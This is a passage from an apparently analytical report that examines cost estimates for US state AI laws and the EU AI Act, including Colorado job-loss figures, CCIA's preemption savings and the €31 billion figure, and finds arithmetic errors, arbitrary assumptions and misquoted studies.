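Other figures in the same report suggest that 30,359 is too high. Young and colleagues separately estimated the total jobs lost if growth in AI-related jobs fell by 5%, 10% or 15%, and got 2,734, 5,468 and 8,206. The headline figure is nearly four times the largest of these, and almost twice the 15,583 AI-related job postings they counted in Colorado in 2024. The report's summary also has a copying error, giving lost personal income as $8.9 billion. In the body of the report, $8.9 billion is the figure for lost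 business sales, and lost personal income is $4.1 billion.

### The assumed 1%

CSI's better-known figure, 40,000 lost jobs, covers businesses that use AI. Young and colleagues assumed the law would raise production costs by 1% in finance, real estate, healthcare, education, insurance and legal services, and used REMI to model the effect on each industry. In the model, healthcare lost about 13,300 jobs in 2030, real estate 11,000 and finance nearly 10,000. Insurance, education and legal services lost about 5,000 combined.

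The dollar losses look larger in the report's industry chapters because they are totals over eleven years. Healthcare's "nearly $18 billion" is about $1.6 billion a year. The report explains this and tells readers to divide by 11.

They chose the 1% figure rather than calculating it, and gave three reasons: it was cautious, data were scarce, and it would show that "even a minimal cost burden" does serious harm. But 1% of everything a hospital or bank spends, including wages, rent and supplies, is a lot of money to spend on paperwork.

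CSI's own figures give a sense of how much. For a separate estimate of what the law would cost personnel departments, Young and colleagues used data from the research firm Gartner. The average company spends $2,810 per employee on human resources, which is about 1.5% of its operating expenses, and 8.4% of that goes on technology. They assumed that the law would raise this technology spending by up to 10%. The extra cost as a share of operating expenses is then:

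1.5% × 8.4% × 10% = 0.0126%

That is about $24 per employee. The assumed 1% is roughly 80 times larger, and equals two thirds of the average company's total spending on human resources. When Young and colleagues put the smaller cost into REMI, they got 1,480 lost jobs in 2030.

A bank would also have had to assess its loan software, and a hospital its diagnostic software, so their costs would have been higher than this, perhaps several times higher. Justifying a multiple of 80 would require listing the assessments, staff and legal fees involved, which CSI did not do. Even the 10% figure has a weak basis, because it comes from research on how many work tasks language models could affect, not on compliance costs.

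Costs can instead be estimated from hours and wages. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, describes how economists did this for risk assessments under California's privacy rules. After talking to people in the industry, they allowed 120 hours per company in the first year at an average of $56.40 an hour, which comes to $6,768. The 120 hours may be too few, but because the estimate gives both hours and wages, a critic can say which number is wrong and by how much. For a company with $50 million in annual costs, CSI's 1% would be $500,000, though the Californian figure covers one duty under a different set of rules.

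Longe's brief on Florida also used a 1% figure, for the efficiency businesses would lose because red tape kept them from using AI well. Longe modelled "stringent AI regulations" in Florida, in other states or both, rather than any particular law. Longe also added a loss for individual workers, largest for high earners such as lawyers and financial analysts, but didn't give its size. The estimated total loss averaged $38 billion a year from 2026 to 2035, or 1.94% of Florida's GDP.

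In a review of other people's work, Young and colleagues described the Florida study as "based solely on an empirical assumption of a 1% drop in productivity" and calculated what such a drop would do to Colorado. Crenshaw and Richards then wrote that CSI "projects a 1% decline in productivity in Colorado resulting from the law". CSI had assumed 1% higher costs in six industries and, separately, tested the Florida study's assumption, but it had not projected a decline. Whichever assumption the Chamber meant, it treated it as a finding and applied it to the whole country to get 713,000 lost jobs and $53.7 billion in lost GDP.

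The Chamber's smaller estimate is odder. Crenshaw and Richards wrote that Colorado's rules, applied nationwide, could slow small businesses' investment in AI by 0.17% and eliminate 92,000 jobs. At that rate, stopping the investment altogether would eliminate 54 million jobs. The Chamber may have meant 17%, which is 0.17 as a decimal and is the percentage that CSI took from Europe. Stopping the investment would then eliminate about 540,000 jobs, which is more plausible.

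Both national figures also depend on every state adopting a law like Colorado's, and no other state did. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, a review by the director of New York University's Center on Technology Policy, describes a "near total collapse" of broad laws against algorithmic discrimination in 2026 (Brennen, 2026).

### What the economic models can and cannot establish

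The REMI model links a region's industries, households and prices. An economist enters a change, such as a 1% rise in hospitals' costs, and the model calculates the consequences: hospitals charge more, lose some business to other states and hire fewer people, so households spend less in local shops. If an economist already knew that Colorado's employers would have to spend another $99 million on personnel software, REMI would be a sensible way to estimate the knock-on effects. It cannot establish whether they would spend $99 million, $10 million or nothing, because the economist has to enter that amount.

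In CSI's results, the insurance industry's output rose in the first year before falling. Young and colleagues suggested that it rose because companies would probably buy more insurance to comply with the law. But the only change they described entering into the model was a rise in insurers' costs. The model did not include companies buying insurance because of the law, so its results could not confirm their guess.

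The choice of input can determine whether jobs rise or fall. In CSI's runs, higher production costs reduced employment, but lower productivity at first increased it, because in REMI a less productive company has to hire more people to produce the same amount. Employment fell later, as businesses moved to more productive states, so the result also depends on which years are reported. If every state had the same rule, as in the Chamber's scenario, businesses could not avoid the loss of productivity by moving to another state.

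The Florida study used a different model, OG-USA, whose code is public. It simulates people of different ages who work, save and retire. The Policy Simulation Library's *OG-Core* describes the underlying software as a tool for analysing fiscal policy, such as taxes. The library's *Model Overview* calls productivity growth "exogenous", which means that the user supplies it. The brief cites an account of the simulation by Richard Evans, one of the model's maintainers. *OG-Core*, a later presentation of the model by DeBacker and Evans (2025), lists him as senior economist at the Abundance Institute. Evans is an expert on the model, but not on how much a law would reduce efficiency.

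Textbook growth accounting shows how a 1% assumption produced a loss of nearly 2%. If capital earns about a third of national income and labour two thirds, then approximately:

change in GDP = change in efficiency + ⅓ × change in capital + ⅔ × change in employment

Longe reports that capital fell by 1.66% and employment by 0.50% on average. Adding the effects of those declines on GDP, 0.55% and 0.33%, to the assumed 1% loss of efficiency gives about 1.9%. OG-USA is more elaborate than this calculation, so the match is partly luck. But more than half of the result is the assumed efficiency loss, and the rest is the model's estimate of how investment and work respond to it.

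The brief then misreads its own table. It warns of "losing 54,000 jobs every year" and says that a 1.4% annual fall in wages "would compound over time". But each figure in the table is the gap in that year between Florida with the extra regulation and Florida without it. Employment is 64,100 lower in 2026 and 47,500 lower in 2035. Wages are 1.28% lower at the start and 1.58% lower at the end, whereas a 1.4% fall that compounded for ten years would leave them 13% lower.

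The Florida and national estimates share an assumption of 1%, but their results differ widely. Longe estimated a loss of $37.4 billion for Florida in 2030. Crenshaw and Richards estimated $53.7 billion for the entire United States in the same year, so Florida alone would account for 70% of the national loss. The Florida loss is 1.9% of the state's GDP, while the national loss is about 0.15% of US GDP, using the official 2030 forecast of $36.4 trillion that CCIA quotes.

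Longe's additional assumption about workers may explain part of this thirteenfold difference. The Chamber might also have applied its 1% to only some industries, but Crenshaw and Richards do not say whether it did. Anyone who cites both numbers for the same argument is relying on estimates that can hardly both be right.

### Crediting preemption with the whole gain from AI

CCIA did not use a model like REMI, so its reasoning is easier to follow. It divided the $600 billion into two parts.

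The smaller part, $39 billion, is what the federal government would save on consultants, accountants, lawyers and other professional services. The government spends about $126 billion a year on these, or $1.3 trillion over a decade. CCIA's own research had found that workers who use AI are 15% more productive. CCIA assumed that a single national rule would increase AI adoption in these firms by 20%, and multiplied the two to get a 3% gain in productivity, which comes to $39 billion of the $1.3 trillion.

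That multiplication is correct only if the share of workers using AI rises by 20 percentage points. If half of workers already use it and their number rises by 20%, the share rises by only 10 points, and the saving is about $20 billion. CCIA also assumed that competitive bidding would make contractors pass the whole saving on to the government.

The larger part, $561 billion, is extra tax revenue. CCIA started from a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035, which is about $660 billion in that year. The federal government collects 17.3% of GDP in taxes. CCIA assumed the gain would grow gradually from 2026, counted 17.3% of each year's gain as tax revenue and added up the ten years.

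Penn Wharton forecast how much AI would add to the economy, and CCIA attributed the entire gain to preemption. For that to be right, AI would have to add nothing to American GDP before 2036 unless Congress overrode the states. But CCIA itself expected adoption to continue without preemption, though more slowly. It wrote that adoption "would likely slow significantly", and in the procurement half of the same estimate it put the difference at 20%.

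Applying that 20% to both halves gives a very different total:

| | CCIA's estimate | With 20% throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Savings on procurement | $39 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra tax revenue | $561 billion | $112 billion |
| Total | $600 billion | $151 billion |

The $112 billion is 20% of Penn Wharton's forecast, which is the gain from preemption only if the forecast describes a country without it. If Penn Wharton already assumed a single national rule, preemption would account for a sixth of the forecast, or about $94 billion. The 20% is also an assumption. CCIA introduced it with an "if" and offered no evidence that state laws reduce adoption by that much.

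### Are the assumptions conservative?

The authors anticipated the criticism that their assumptions were arbitrary and replied that the assumptions were low. Young and colleagues called a 1% rise in costs "highly conservative". Longe expected the real damage to be worse, because AI is becoming essential to more industries, gains value as more people use it, and attracts skilled workers who can move. CCIA pointed out that it had used the most cautious of four recent forecasts. The highest, from the investment company Vanguard, implied a gain of $5.3 trillion a year by 2035, eight times as much as the forecast CCIA used.

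CSI also defended the Florida assumption more specifically, by treating the 1% as growth that a state would miss and comparing it with estimates of AI's effect on productivity. The IMF, Goldman Sachs and McKinsey estimate that AI will add between 0.1% and 1.5%. If those are annual rates, a one-time loss of 1% equals eight months of AI's productivity gains at the top of the range and ten years at the bottom. So anyone who expects AI to transform the economy can fairly call 1% modest.

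These forecasts measure the benefits of AI, but the argument depends on the share of those benefits that a rule would take away. A bank that has to write an impact assessment for its lending software keeps using the software. CCIA's result is not cautious, because it combines a cautious forecast of the benefits with the assumption that a rule would take away 100% of them.

Young and colleagues could have tested their assumed 1% cost increase by trying other values. If REMI's output rises in proportion to the input here, as it did in the venture capital step, a 0.1% increase would mean about 4,000 lost jobs, and the 0.0126% increase implied by CSI's personnel figures would mean about 500. A range of 500 to 40,000 lost jobs would have been a fairer summary of what CSI knew.

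A better argument for high estimates is that compliance costs leave out most of the harm. In *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, a paper for the Cato Institute, Levine (2025) focuses on what society gives up when it regulates. A founder who decides not to start a company has no compliance costs, so a count of hours or fees misses the products that company would have made. The method AEI describes has this weakness. But the missing loss may be small or large, and choosing 1% doesn't measure it. Researchers can look for missing companies by comparing places with and without a rule, but none of the five analyses did this for an AI law.

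None of them subtracted any benefits from the losses either. Young and colleagues wrote that their report mostly left out the effects on consumers, "although surely residents also will bear costs". Colorado passed its law to protect people from unfair decisions about jobs, loans and housing. If it had prevented some of those decisions, that benefit should be counted against the losses. Longe dismissed the benefits of regulation as "questionable" without estimating them.

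### Counting the patchwork

The estimates usually come with a count of AI bills, to support the argument that companies will have to obey so many conflicting laws that they give up on new products. Crenshaw and Richards cited more than 1,100 AI-related bills in the states in 2025, and CCIA cited 1,134. In March 2026 David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, said there were 1,200 that year and that fifty states were "going in fifty different directions". By June there were over 1,500, according to Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026).

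The counts are accurate, but most bills fail and most of the laws that pass require nothing of AI companies. The legislative tracking firm MultiState went through the 2025 laws one by one, and MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) gives the results up to that November. Of 1,136 bills, 136 had become law. They divide as follows:

| What the law does | Number of laws |
|---|---|
| Mostly restricts deepfakes or other particular uses of AI | 65 |
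| Binds only public bodies | 19 |
| Imposes no mandate, for instance by setting up a study group | 26 |
| Imposes a mandate on private developers or users of AI | 26 |

MultiState defines "AI-related" broadly enough to include driverless cars, facial recognition and money for AI education. Even the 26 mandates are mostly narrow. A Nevada law stops public utilities from letting AI make the final decision to cut off service in an emergency, and an Oregon law stops anything that isn't human from using certain nursing titles. Only one mandate, California's SB 53, was a frontier safety rule, though New York's RAISE Act followed in December.

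MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* put the final count for the year at 144 laws. Of these, 28 placed mandates on private companies, or roughly one for every two states. CCIA had predicted that each state could pass two or three AI laws a year, "each conflicting with one or more other states' laws". It calculated this rate by dividing all the enacted laws by fifty, including those that bind no company, and it gave no list of conflicts.

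Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, responded to Sacks by examining a longer period. Of 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025, Hayden found that 33 (12%), in 12 states, had rules specifically for developers or users of AI. The number of states looks slightly low, because MultiState's list for 2025 alone covers 13. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* found 27 laws in 14 states over the same three years. The definitions differ, but both counts are about thirty laws, far fewer than a thousand. Hayden does not oppose preemption as such and considers a carefully drafted federal standard compatible with these findings.

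Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, had already examined the claim during the 2025 fight in Congress over a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"*, Adler found that about 40% of the bills were not really about AI. About 90% of the rest set no specific requirements for developers, and about 80% of state bills fail anyway. At those rates, about 60 of 1,000 bills would bind developers, and perhaps 12 of those would become law. Adler doubted that more than 40 proposals a year mattered for frontier development.

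The Consumer Federation of America (2025) compared the total with the nearly 250,000 bills of all kinds that state legislators had introduced the year before. AI bills account for less than half of one per cent of that number.

Counting laws is of limited use to both sides, because one strict law in a large state can matter more than fifty study groups. Crenshaw and Richards argue that a business operating nationwide has to follow the rules of the most restrictive state, wherever the business is based. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* adds that states copy each other's mistakes, and gives Colorado's law as an example. A representative of the KC Tech Council, a business group in Kansas City, told S&P Global Market Intelligence that most technology companies find it very hard to work under a patchwork of rules. Garmin has a team for data privacy and AI compliance, but some smaller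 companies can't devote such resources to it.

These arguments need examples of laws that a company cannot obey at the same time, or can obey together only at great expense. Adler asked critics to name the contradictions, but they are hard to find among frontier safety rules. A developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents also meets California's 15-day deadline, and an audit for Illinois breaks no rule in New York or California. Few other states are adopting similar laws. Brennen found that Illinois was the only state close to passing a full frontier law in the first half of 2026, while Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections.

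State laws are more of a patchwork for companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support. California and New York passed the first two in 2025, and Brennen counted 14 more in the first half of 2026. Most build on the first two, but they differ over age verification and parental supervision, so a small company with one product may need several versions of it. Federal preemption might not help that company much, because when President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge burdensome state AI laws, he listed child safety among the subjects to leave to the states.

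## How the EU AI Act came to cost €31 billion

American opponents of AI laws often cite Europe as a warning, and the best-known estimate of the EU AI Act's cost is €31 billion over five years. That figure dates from July 2021, three months after the European Commission proposed the law and three years before it entered into force. A Washington think tank derived it from a study that the Commission had paid for, whose own estimate for Europe was much lower.

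### Pricing each duty

The Commission hired CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone to estimate what its rules would cost. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) priced five duties that the Commission had outlined in a 2020 white paper. They listed the tasks each duty involved, such as checking data or holding meetings, and relied on standard tables used by the German government to estimate how many minutes each task would take. They multiplied the time by €32 an hour, the average EU wage in information and communication, and added the cost of extra staff and of purchases such as security tests.

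| Duty | Hours | Labour | Extra staff and purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | €2,763 | – | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | 37 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113 | €3,627 | – | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | 343 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

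They estimated that a typical custom-built AI system costs €170,000. The €29,277 total is 17.2% of that, the overhead that people have quoted ever since.

The 17% applied to a system that the law covered, built by a company that wasn't already doing any of the required work. Renda and colleagues expected most companies to be doing some of it, since businesses that sell AI have their own reasons to test whether it works. Allowing for this reduced the overhead to 11% by 2025. They based the allowance largely on guesswork, assuming that the IT industry, which they considered the best prepared, could avoid half the cost and that other industries would partly or fully catch up.

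Certification by an outside body would add €16,800 to €23,000 per system, or another 10% to 14% of the development cost. The full overhead for a high-risk system built from scratch would therefore be closer to 30% than 17%.

Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, questioned the €32 wage, which industry participants at the study's own workshop had already called too low. Doubling the wage, including for the extra staff, would raise the overhead from 17% to 31%. Renda and colleagues also left out the fees of outside lawyers and consultants, and did not put a price on the sales a company loses while it waits for a certificate.

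The method of scaling up from one system to the whole economy also raised the estimate. It involved dividing all spending on AI by €170,000 and charging each resulting "unit" the full cost. But a company that sells the same program to a hundred hospitals instead of ten does not have to write ten times as much documentation. In 2022, *The AI Act*, by Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues, tested the method on a model company with 150 employees and €23.2 million in revenue. The method gave a compliance cost of about €4 million, or 17.3% of revenue, and implied that the equivalent of 70.6 full-time employees would work on compliance. Counting the tasks and software the company would need instead gave €301,200, or 1.3% of revenue, and fewer than three employees.

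### From 17% to €31 billion

Renda and colleagues used two forecasts of the AI market. In the higher one, European spending on AI grew from €15 billion in 2021 to €66 billion in 2025. As an intermediate step, they worked out what the five duties would cost if they applied to all of that spending and no company was already doing any of the work. The annual costs from 2021 to 2025 were €2.7 billion, €3.8 billion, €5.5 billion, €7.9 billion and €11.4 billion, which add up to €31.3 billion.

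In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, a report for the Center for Data Innovation, Mueller wrote that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. In the accompanying press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller put the 2025 cost at €10.9 billion. That is slightly below the study's figure for that year, so the calculations may have differed in some detail, but the five-year totals match.

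The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy with ‘warnings’* (2021) advised readers to look up the board members of such think tanks before trusting their reports. A better reason to doubt the study is that its higher row of figures showed the cost of regulating every AI system in Europe, including spam filters and film recommendations, although nobody had proposed regulating them all.

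Mueller also said that compliance costs would reduce AI investment by "almost 20 percent". This appears to be the 17% overhead again, rounded up and treated as a fall in investment. A 17% rise in cost does not generally cut purchases by 17%. If a company had a fixed AI budget of €100,000 and had to spend an extra 17.2% on each system, it would get about €85,000 worth of AI, a fall of about 15%. A company that badly needed the software would raise its budget, and one with little interest might drop the project.

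The two headline numbers, a €31 billion cost and a one-fifth drop in investment, also conflict. The €31 billion is 17% of all the investment in the forecast, but investment that never took place would have no compliance costs. If investment fell by a fifth, the total cost would be about €25 billion.

*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), Mueller's report for ITIF, states in its introduction that the €31 billion estimate excludes deterred investment in start-ups, slower adoption of digital technology and the departure of entrepreneurs. Those losses might be real, but adding them would not correct the estimate.

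### CEPS's objections

CEPS published a rebuttal in September 2021. CEPS was defending its own work, and the Commission had been its client, but the rebuttal's main points are easy to verify.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objected that the main duties applied only to high-risk systems. The study had assumed that 10% of AI systems were high-risk, and the Commission expected between 5% and 15%. CEPS also pointed out that Mueller had ignored the allowance for work that companies already did.

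Mueller had written that about 35% of the economy, including education, health and finance, fell into the high-risk category. CEPS answered that the law covered particular applications, not whole sectors. In education, for example, it covered systems that assess students or decide who is admitted, but would not cover a school's timetabling software. The European Commission had rejected regulation by sector in its impact assessment because even a sensitive sector can have low-risk applications, such as software that manages documents for courts.

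The table shows the five-year total recalculated for different shares of high-risk AI, using the study's higher market forecast throughout. The third column includes the allowance for work that companies already do, and the last adds the cost of certification.

| Share of AI that is high-risk | Five duties, no allowance | Five duties, with allowance | With allowance and certification |
|---|---|---|---|
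| 100% | €31.3 billion | €24.2 billion | €44.2 billion |
| 35% | €11.0 billion | €8.5 billion | €15.5 billion |
| 15% | €4.7 billion | €3.6 billion | €6.6 billion |
| 10% | €3.1 billion | €2.4 billion | €4.4 billion |
| 5% | €1.6 billion | €1.2 billion | €2.2 billion |

The fairest single figure from the study is €4.4 billion, about a seventh of the €31 billion headline figure. Doubling the wage for the five duties would raise it to about €6.4 billion, while using the lower market forecast would cut it by more than half. Even if every application in Mueller's high-risk sectors had been high-risk, the 17% overhead would have cost €11 billion. With certification included, the total would reach €31 billion only if about 70% of all European AI spending went on high-risk systems.

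### €400,000 for a small firm

Mueller also estimated that a small business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 in compliance costs for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits. Most of the money would go on a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products, with records to show that staff follow them.

CEPS replied that its study gave different numbers, €193,000 to €330,000 to set the system up and €71,400 a year to maintain it, and that Mueller had probably just added the two upper figures. He probably had, but CEPS was wrong to treat the sum as his invention. Renda and colleagues also added the setup and maintenance costs in the study, and reported a combined first-year cost of €264,400 to €401,450 for a company with 100 employees and no existing system.

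The estimate came from one person, Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips, who based it on the rules for medical devices. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the study's workshop thought his figures were the most realistic. The largest items at the top of the range were €160,100 to set up the system, €65,100 for an outside audit and €62,400 a year for an employee to maintain it.

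A company would pay the full amount only if it made a high-risk product, had no quality management system, needed outside certification and was at the top of every range. Many would not need the certification, because the Commission planned to require outside assessment mainly for AI in products that already needed it, such as medical devices, and to let most other providers check their own systems. Without the outside audits and reviews, the €401,450 falls to €287,300. For a company that already had a quality management system, Renda and colleagues put the one-off cost at €117,750 to €174,800. A business that only buys a high-risk system does not have to set up any of this.

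The 40% of profits is also a first-year figure. A company with €1 million in annual profit that spread the set-up cost over five years would pay about €137,000 a year, or 14% of its profits. The 40% figure is still the best-supported number in Mueller's report. Even 14% is a heavy burden for one product and could easily persuade a small company not to build it, and CEPS accepted that the costs were significant for small firms.

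### How much AI is high-risk?

Mueller answered the criticism in an article that appears on ITIF's site as *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’*. He said his figure accounted for quality management systems, and that the debate depended on "what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk". Commission staff told the same reporter that they had left these management systems out because most companies making AI already had them, so including them would be "misleading".

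Mueller had found a real gap. The law requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, but the study's totals for the whole economy are calculated as if every product went through a one-off examination instead. Renda and colleagues themselves reported that outside bodies rarely, if ever, examine software this way. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, also noted that the Commission had dropped some categories of cost that the study included, but they said Mueller had missed the difference between the two documents.

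However, the gap is too small to justify the €31 billion figure. To make up the difference between €4.4 billion and €31 billion, about 80,000 companies would each have to build a management system from scratch at the highest price. The €31 billion also seems to include no management systems, because 17% of all AI spending accounts for the full amount.

Mueller was right that the Commission's 10% figure for the share of high-risk systems was uncertain, because the Commission had assumed it before anyone had classified a large sample of systems under the law. The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business Safe Bets* has since used a language model to classify 628 German AI start-ups, and it recommends that the EU revisit its assumptions about the share. Start-ups surveyed about their own products have also tended to expect a share above 10%.

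These results are hard to use in the cost estimate. The appliedAI Institute classified each start-up by its riskiest use of AI, so a company with nine harmless products and one for screening job applicants would count as high-risk. The estimate depends on the high-risk share of all AI spending, including what large companies spend on AI for advertising, logistics and office software. If the true share were 20%, twice what the Commission assumed, the five-year cost would be just under €9 billion.

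### Later uses of the figures

Coverage of the study soon repeated its figures without their conditions. The headline of DataGuidance's *EU* notice said compliance would cost "17% of total AI investment costs", without mentioning high-risk systems. ITIF's *Europe’s Proposed A.I. Law Could Cost Its Economy $36 Billion* (2021) gave American readers the total in dollars. In the financial press, Carvill's *AI investing set to take a hammer blow?* repeated the 20% fall in investment and a cost of more than €10 billion a year. The American debate also includes an unrelated 17%, the fall in European venture capital deals after the GDPR, which the Common Sense Institute used in its estimate for Colorado.

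The figure for small firms changed too. ITPro's *European AI startups risk being “regulated out of existence”* reported that launching "a single AI-enabled product" could cost a small business around €300,000, and attributed the figure to Commission data. The study's figure was for a high-risk product, and most products that use AI are not high-risk.

In *The Executive Brief* (2025), DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for companies that make or use digital technology, puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year, "assuming 10% of AI products are subject to it", and cites the 2021 study. In that study, €3.3 billion is the upper estimate for the whole world in 2025. The study's range for the EU was €347 million to €726 million, so DIGITALEUROPE's figure is at least four and a half times too high for Europe. Including certification would raise the EU's upper estimate to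 €1.45 billion, still less than half of €3.3 billion.

The mistake is easy to make because the study's executive summary gives only the global range. The law applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, but the global estimate covers a tenth of all AI in the world, including systems that nobody will sell in the EU.

By March 2026, one opinion piece had brought the figures together. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), who runs DIGITALEUROPE, argued for loosening the rules on AI in machinery and medical devices. The €31 billion is in the headline, which an editor may have written, and the article never explains it. The article also says that compliance costs could cut AI investment by 20% and take up to 40% of a small firm's profits, and that the Act "costs" €3.3 billion a year. But the Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply to anyone. Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE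 urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry* then reported the €3.3 billion as the association's own estimate, without mentioning the 2021 study.

Bonefeld-Dahl also gave an initial cost of €320,000 to €600,000 for a company with 50 employees, plus up to €150,000 a year. For the lower figure, Bonefeld-Dahl cited the 2021 study, which gave a range of €216,000 to €319,000 for a 50-person company without a quality management system, including the first year's upkeep. The top of that range apparently became the bottom of the new one, with annual costs added again. The €600,000 comes from a study by the German AI Association, and half of it is an annual operating cost, according to the article's footnote.

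The article's examples are more persuasive than its totals. One manufacturer's production lines kept stopping at night because animals set off the safety barriers. It developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people, but dropped it after looking at what the Act would require. The company is anonymous, so nobody can check the story, but it describes the kind of loss that a count of hours and wages leaves out. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) reports similar accounts from 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. Some participants described avoiding high-risk products or taking longer to develop them. Interviews like these can show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

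People who want lighter rules also cite the savings the Commission promises from simplifying them. The Commission aims to cut administrative costs by 25% for companies and 35% for small and medium-sized ones, or about €37.5 billion a year, according to the EESC's *Employers' Group launches study on AI-powered tools to cut red tape*. This target covers all EU law, so it is not an estimate of what the AI Act costs or of what the changes to the Act proposed in November 2025 would save.

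### What the final Act and the 2026 changes did to the price

Mueller and CEPS were arguing about a draft of the Act. The version adopted in 2024 contains some changes that lower the cost and others that raise it. Under Article 6(3), a system on the high-risk list is exempt from the main duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, which should reduce the share of AI that is regulated. But the provider still has to document why the system is exempt and register it. Some users of high-risk systems must also assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights, a cost that the 2021 study did not include.

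For AI in products, the cost depends on the type of product. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (2025) explains that the Act's duties apply directly to medical devices and machinery, on top of existing safety rules, but apply to cars and aircraft only when the Commission updates the laws for those industries. It also reports that only about 20 of the 44 bodies that certify medical devices planned to seek approval to assess AI. Renda and colleagues had warned in 2021 that a shortage of assessors would raise prices in the early years.

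The European Commission gave similar reasons for proposing changes in November 2025. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and the Commission said the delays could significantly increase compliance costs. HumanXAI (2026) reports that EU lawmakers agreed on 7 May 2026 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) adds that AI that only assists or optimises a product will no longer automatically count as a safety component, so fewer products should be classed as high-risk. However, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a company cannot avoid high-risk status by having a person check the system's output, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*.

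The delay also means that the five years covered by Mueller's 2021 forecast passed without the high-risk duties applying. Companies spent money on preparing, and some may have cancelled projects, but nobody has paid the annual costs that were supposed to add up to €31 billion.

None of these figures includes the cost of the EU's duties for frontier models. Renda and colleagues finished their study in April 2021, and EU lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models later, during the negotiations. Applying the 17% to a $100 million training run would give $17 million, but that assumes a model costing several hundred times as much as a €170,000 system needs several hundred times as many meetings and forms.

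## What privacy law and older regulation show

The cost estimates for AI laws depend on guesses about how companies would respond, but economists can study how companies actually responded to older laws. Several have found less investment or innovation afterwards. Much of this work concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law adopted in April 2016 and enforceable since 25 May 2018. The law often requires companies to get people's consent before using their data. It also gives people the right to see, correct and delete that data, and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue.

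### Fewer venture deals in Europe

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared start-ups' funding rounds in EU countries with those in American states before and after the GDPR took effect. Their difference-in-differences results measure how far European investment fell relative to American investment, which may differ from how much European investment fell. *Marketing Science* published a final version with more data, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, in 2021. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, gives the main figures in *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021).

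The three economists and a colleague then looked at which investors had pulled back. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used 97,717 deals from Europe and the United States. A revised version (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) used a triple-difference design, which also compares industries that use a lot of personal data with those that use little. For example, if European deals fell 30% behind American ones in data-heavy industries and 10% behind in the rest, the method would put the GDPR's effect at roughly 20 percentage points. This removes the effect of anything that hit all European start-ups equally, such as a weak economy.

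| Version | Period | Result after the GDPR took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, 2018 draft | July 2017 to September 2018 | 17.6% fewer deals a week, and 39.6% less money per deal |
| Published version, from INFORMS | January 2014 to April 2019 | 26.1% fewer deals a month |
| Jia and colleagues, June 2025 | 2014 to 2019 | 20.6% fewer deals led by US investors |
| Jin and colleagues, revised | 2014 to 2019 | 19.2% fewer rounds with US investors and no European ones, in data-heavy industries |

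The published version is the best evidence that a technology law reduced investment. It was peer-reviewed, and its data start more than two years before the EU adopted the GDPR. The effect was also larger where the GDPR mattered more, at about 31% for start-ups that relied on data. Deals for companies up to three years old fell by 30.3%. The economists got similar results when they compared Europe with the rest of the world excluding the United States.

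Advocates have mostly quoted the 2018 draft, which covered only four months under the law. The Common Sense Institute used its percentages to model Colorado's AI law. ITIF's *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018) reported a fall of "more than 50 percent". ITIF probably combined the draft's two results, since 17.6% fewer deals with 39.6% less money in each would leave 0.824 × 0.604, or 49.8%, of the original investment. But the draft measured the fall relative to the American trend, so European investment itself could have fallen by much less.

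Comparing Europe with the United States may also exaggerate Europe's loss. When an American investor backs a start-up in Texas instead of one in Germany, the gap widens twice, because investment falls in Europe and rises in the United States. In the 2025 data, American investors did more deals at home and fewer in Europe after the GDPR, which suggests that some investment shifted this way. The similar result for the rest of the world suggests that this shift was not the whole explanation.

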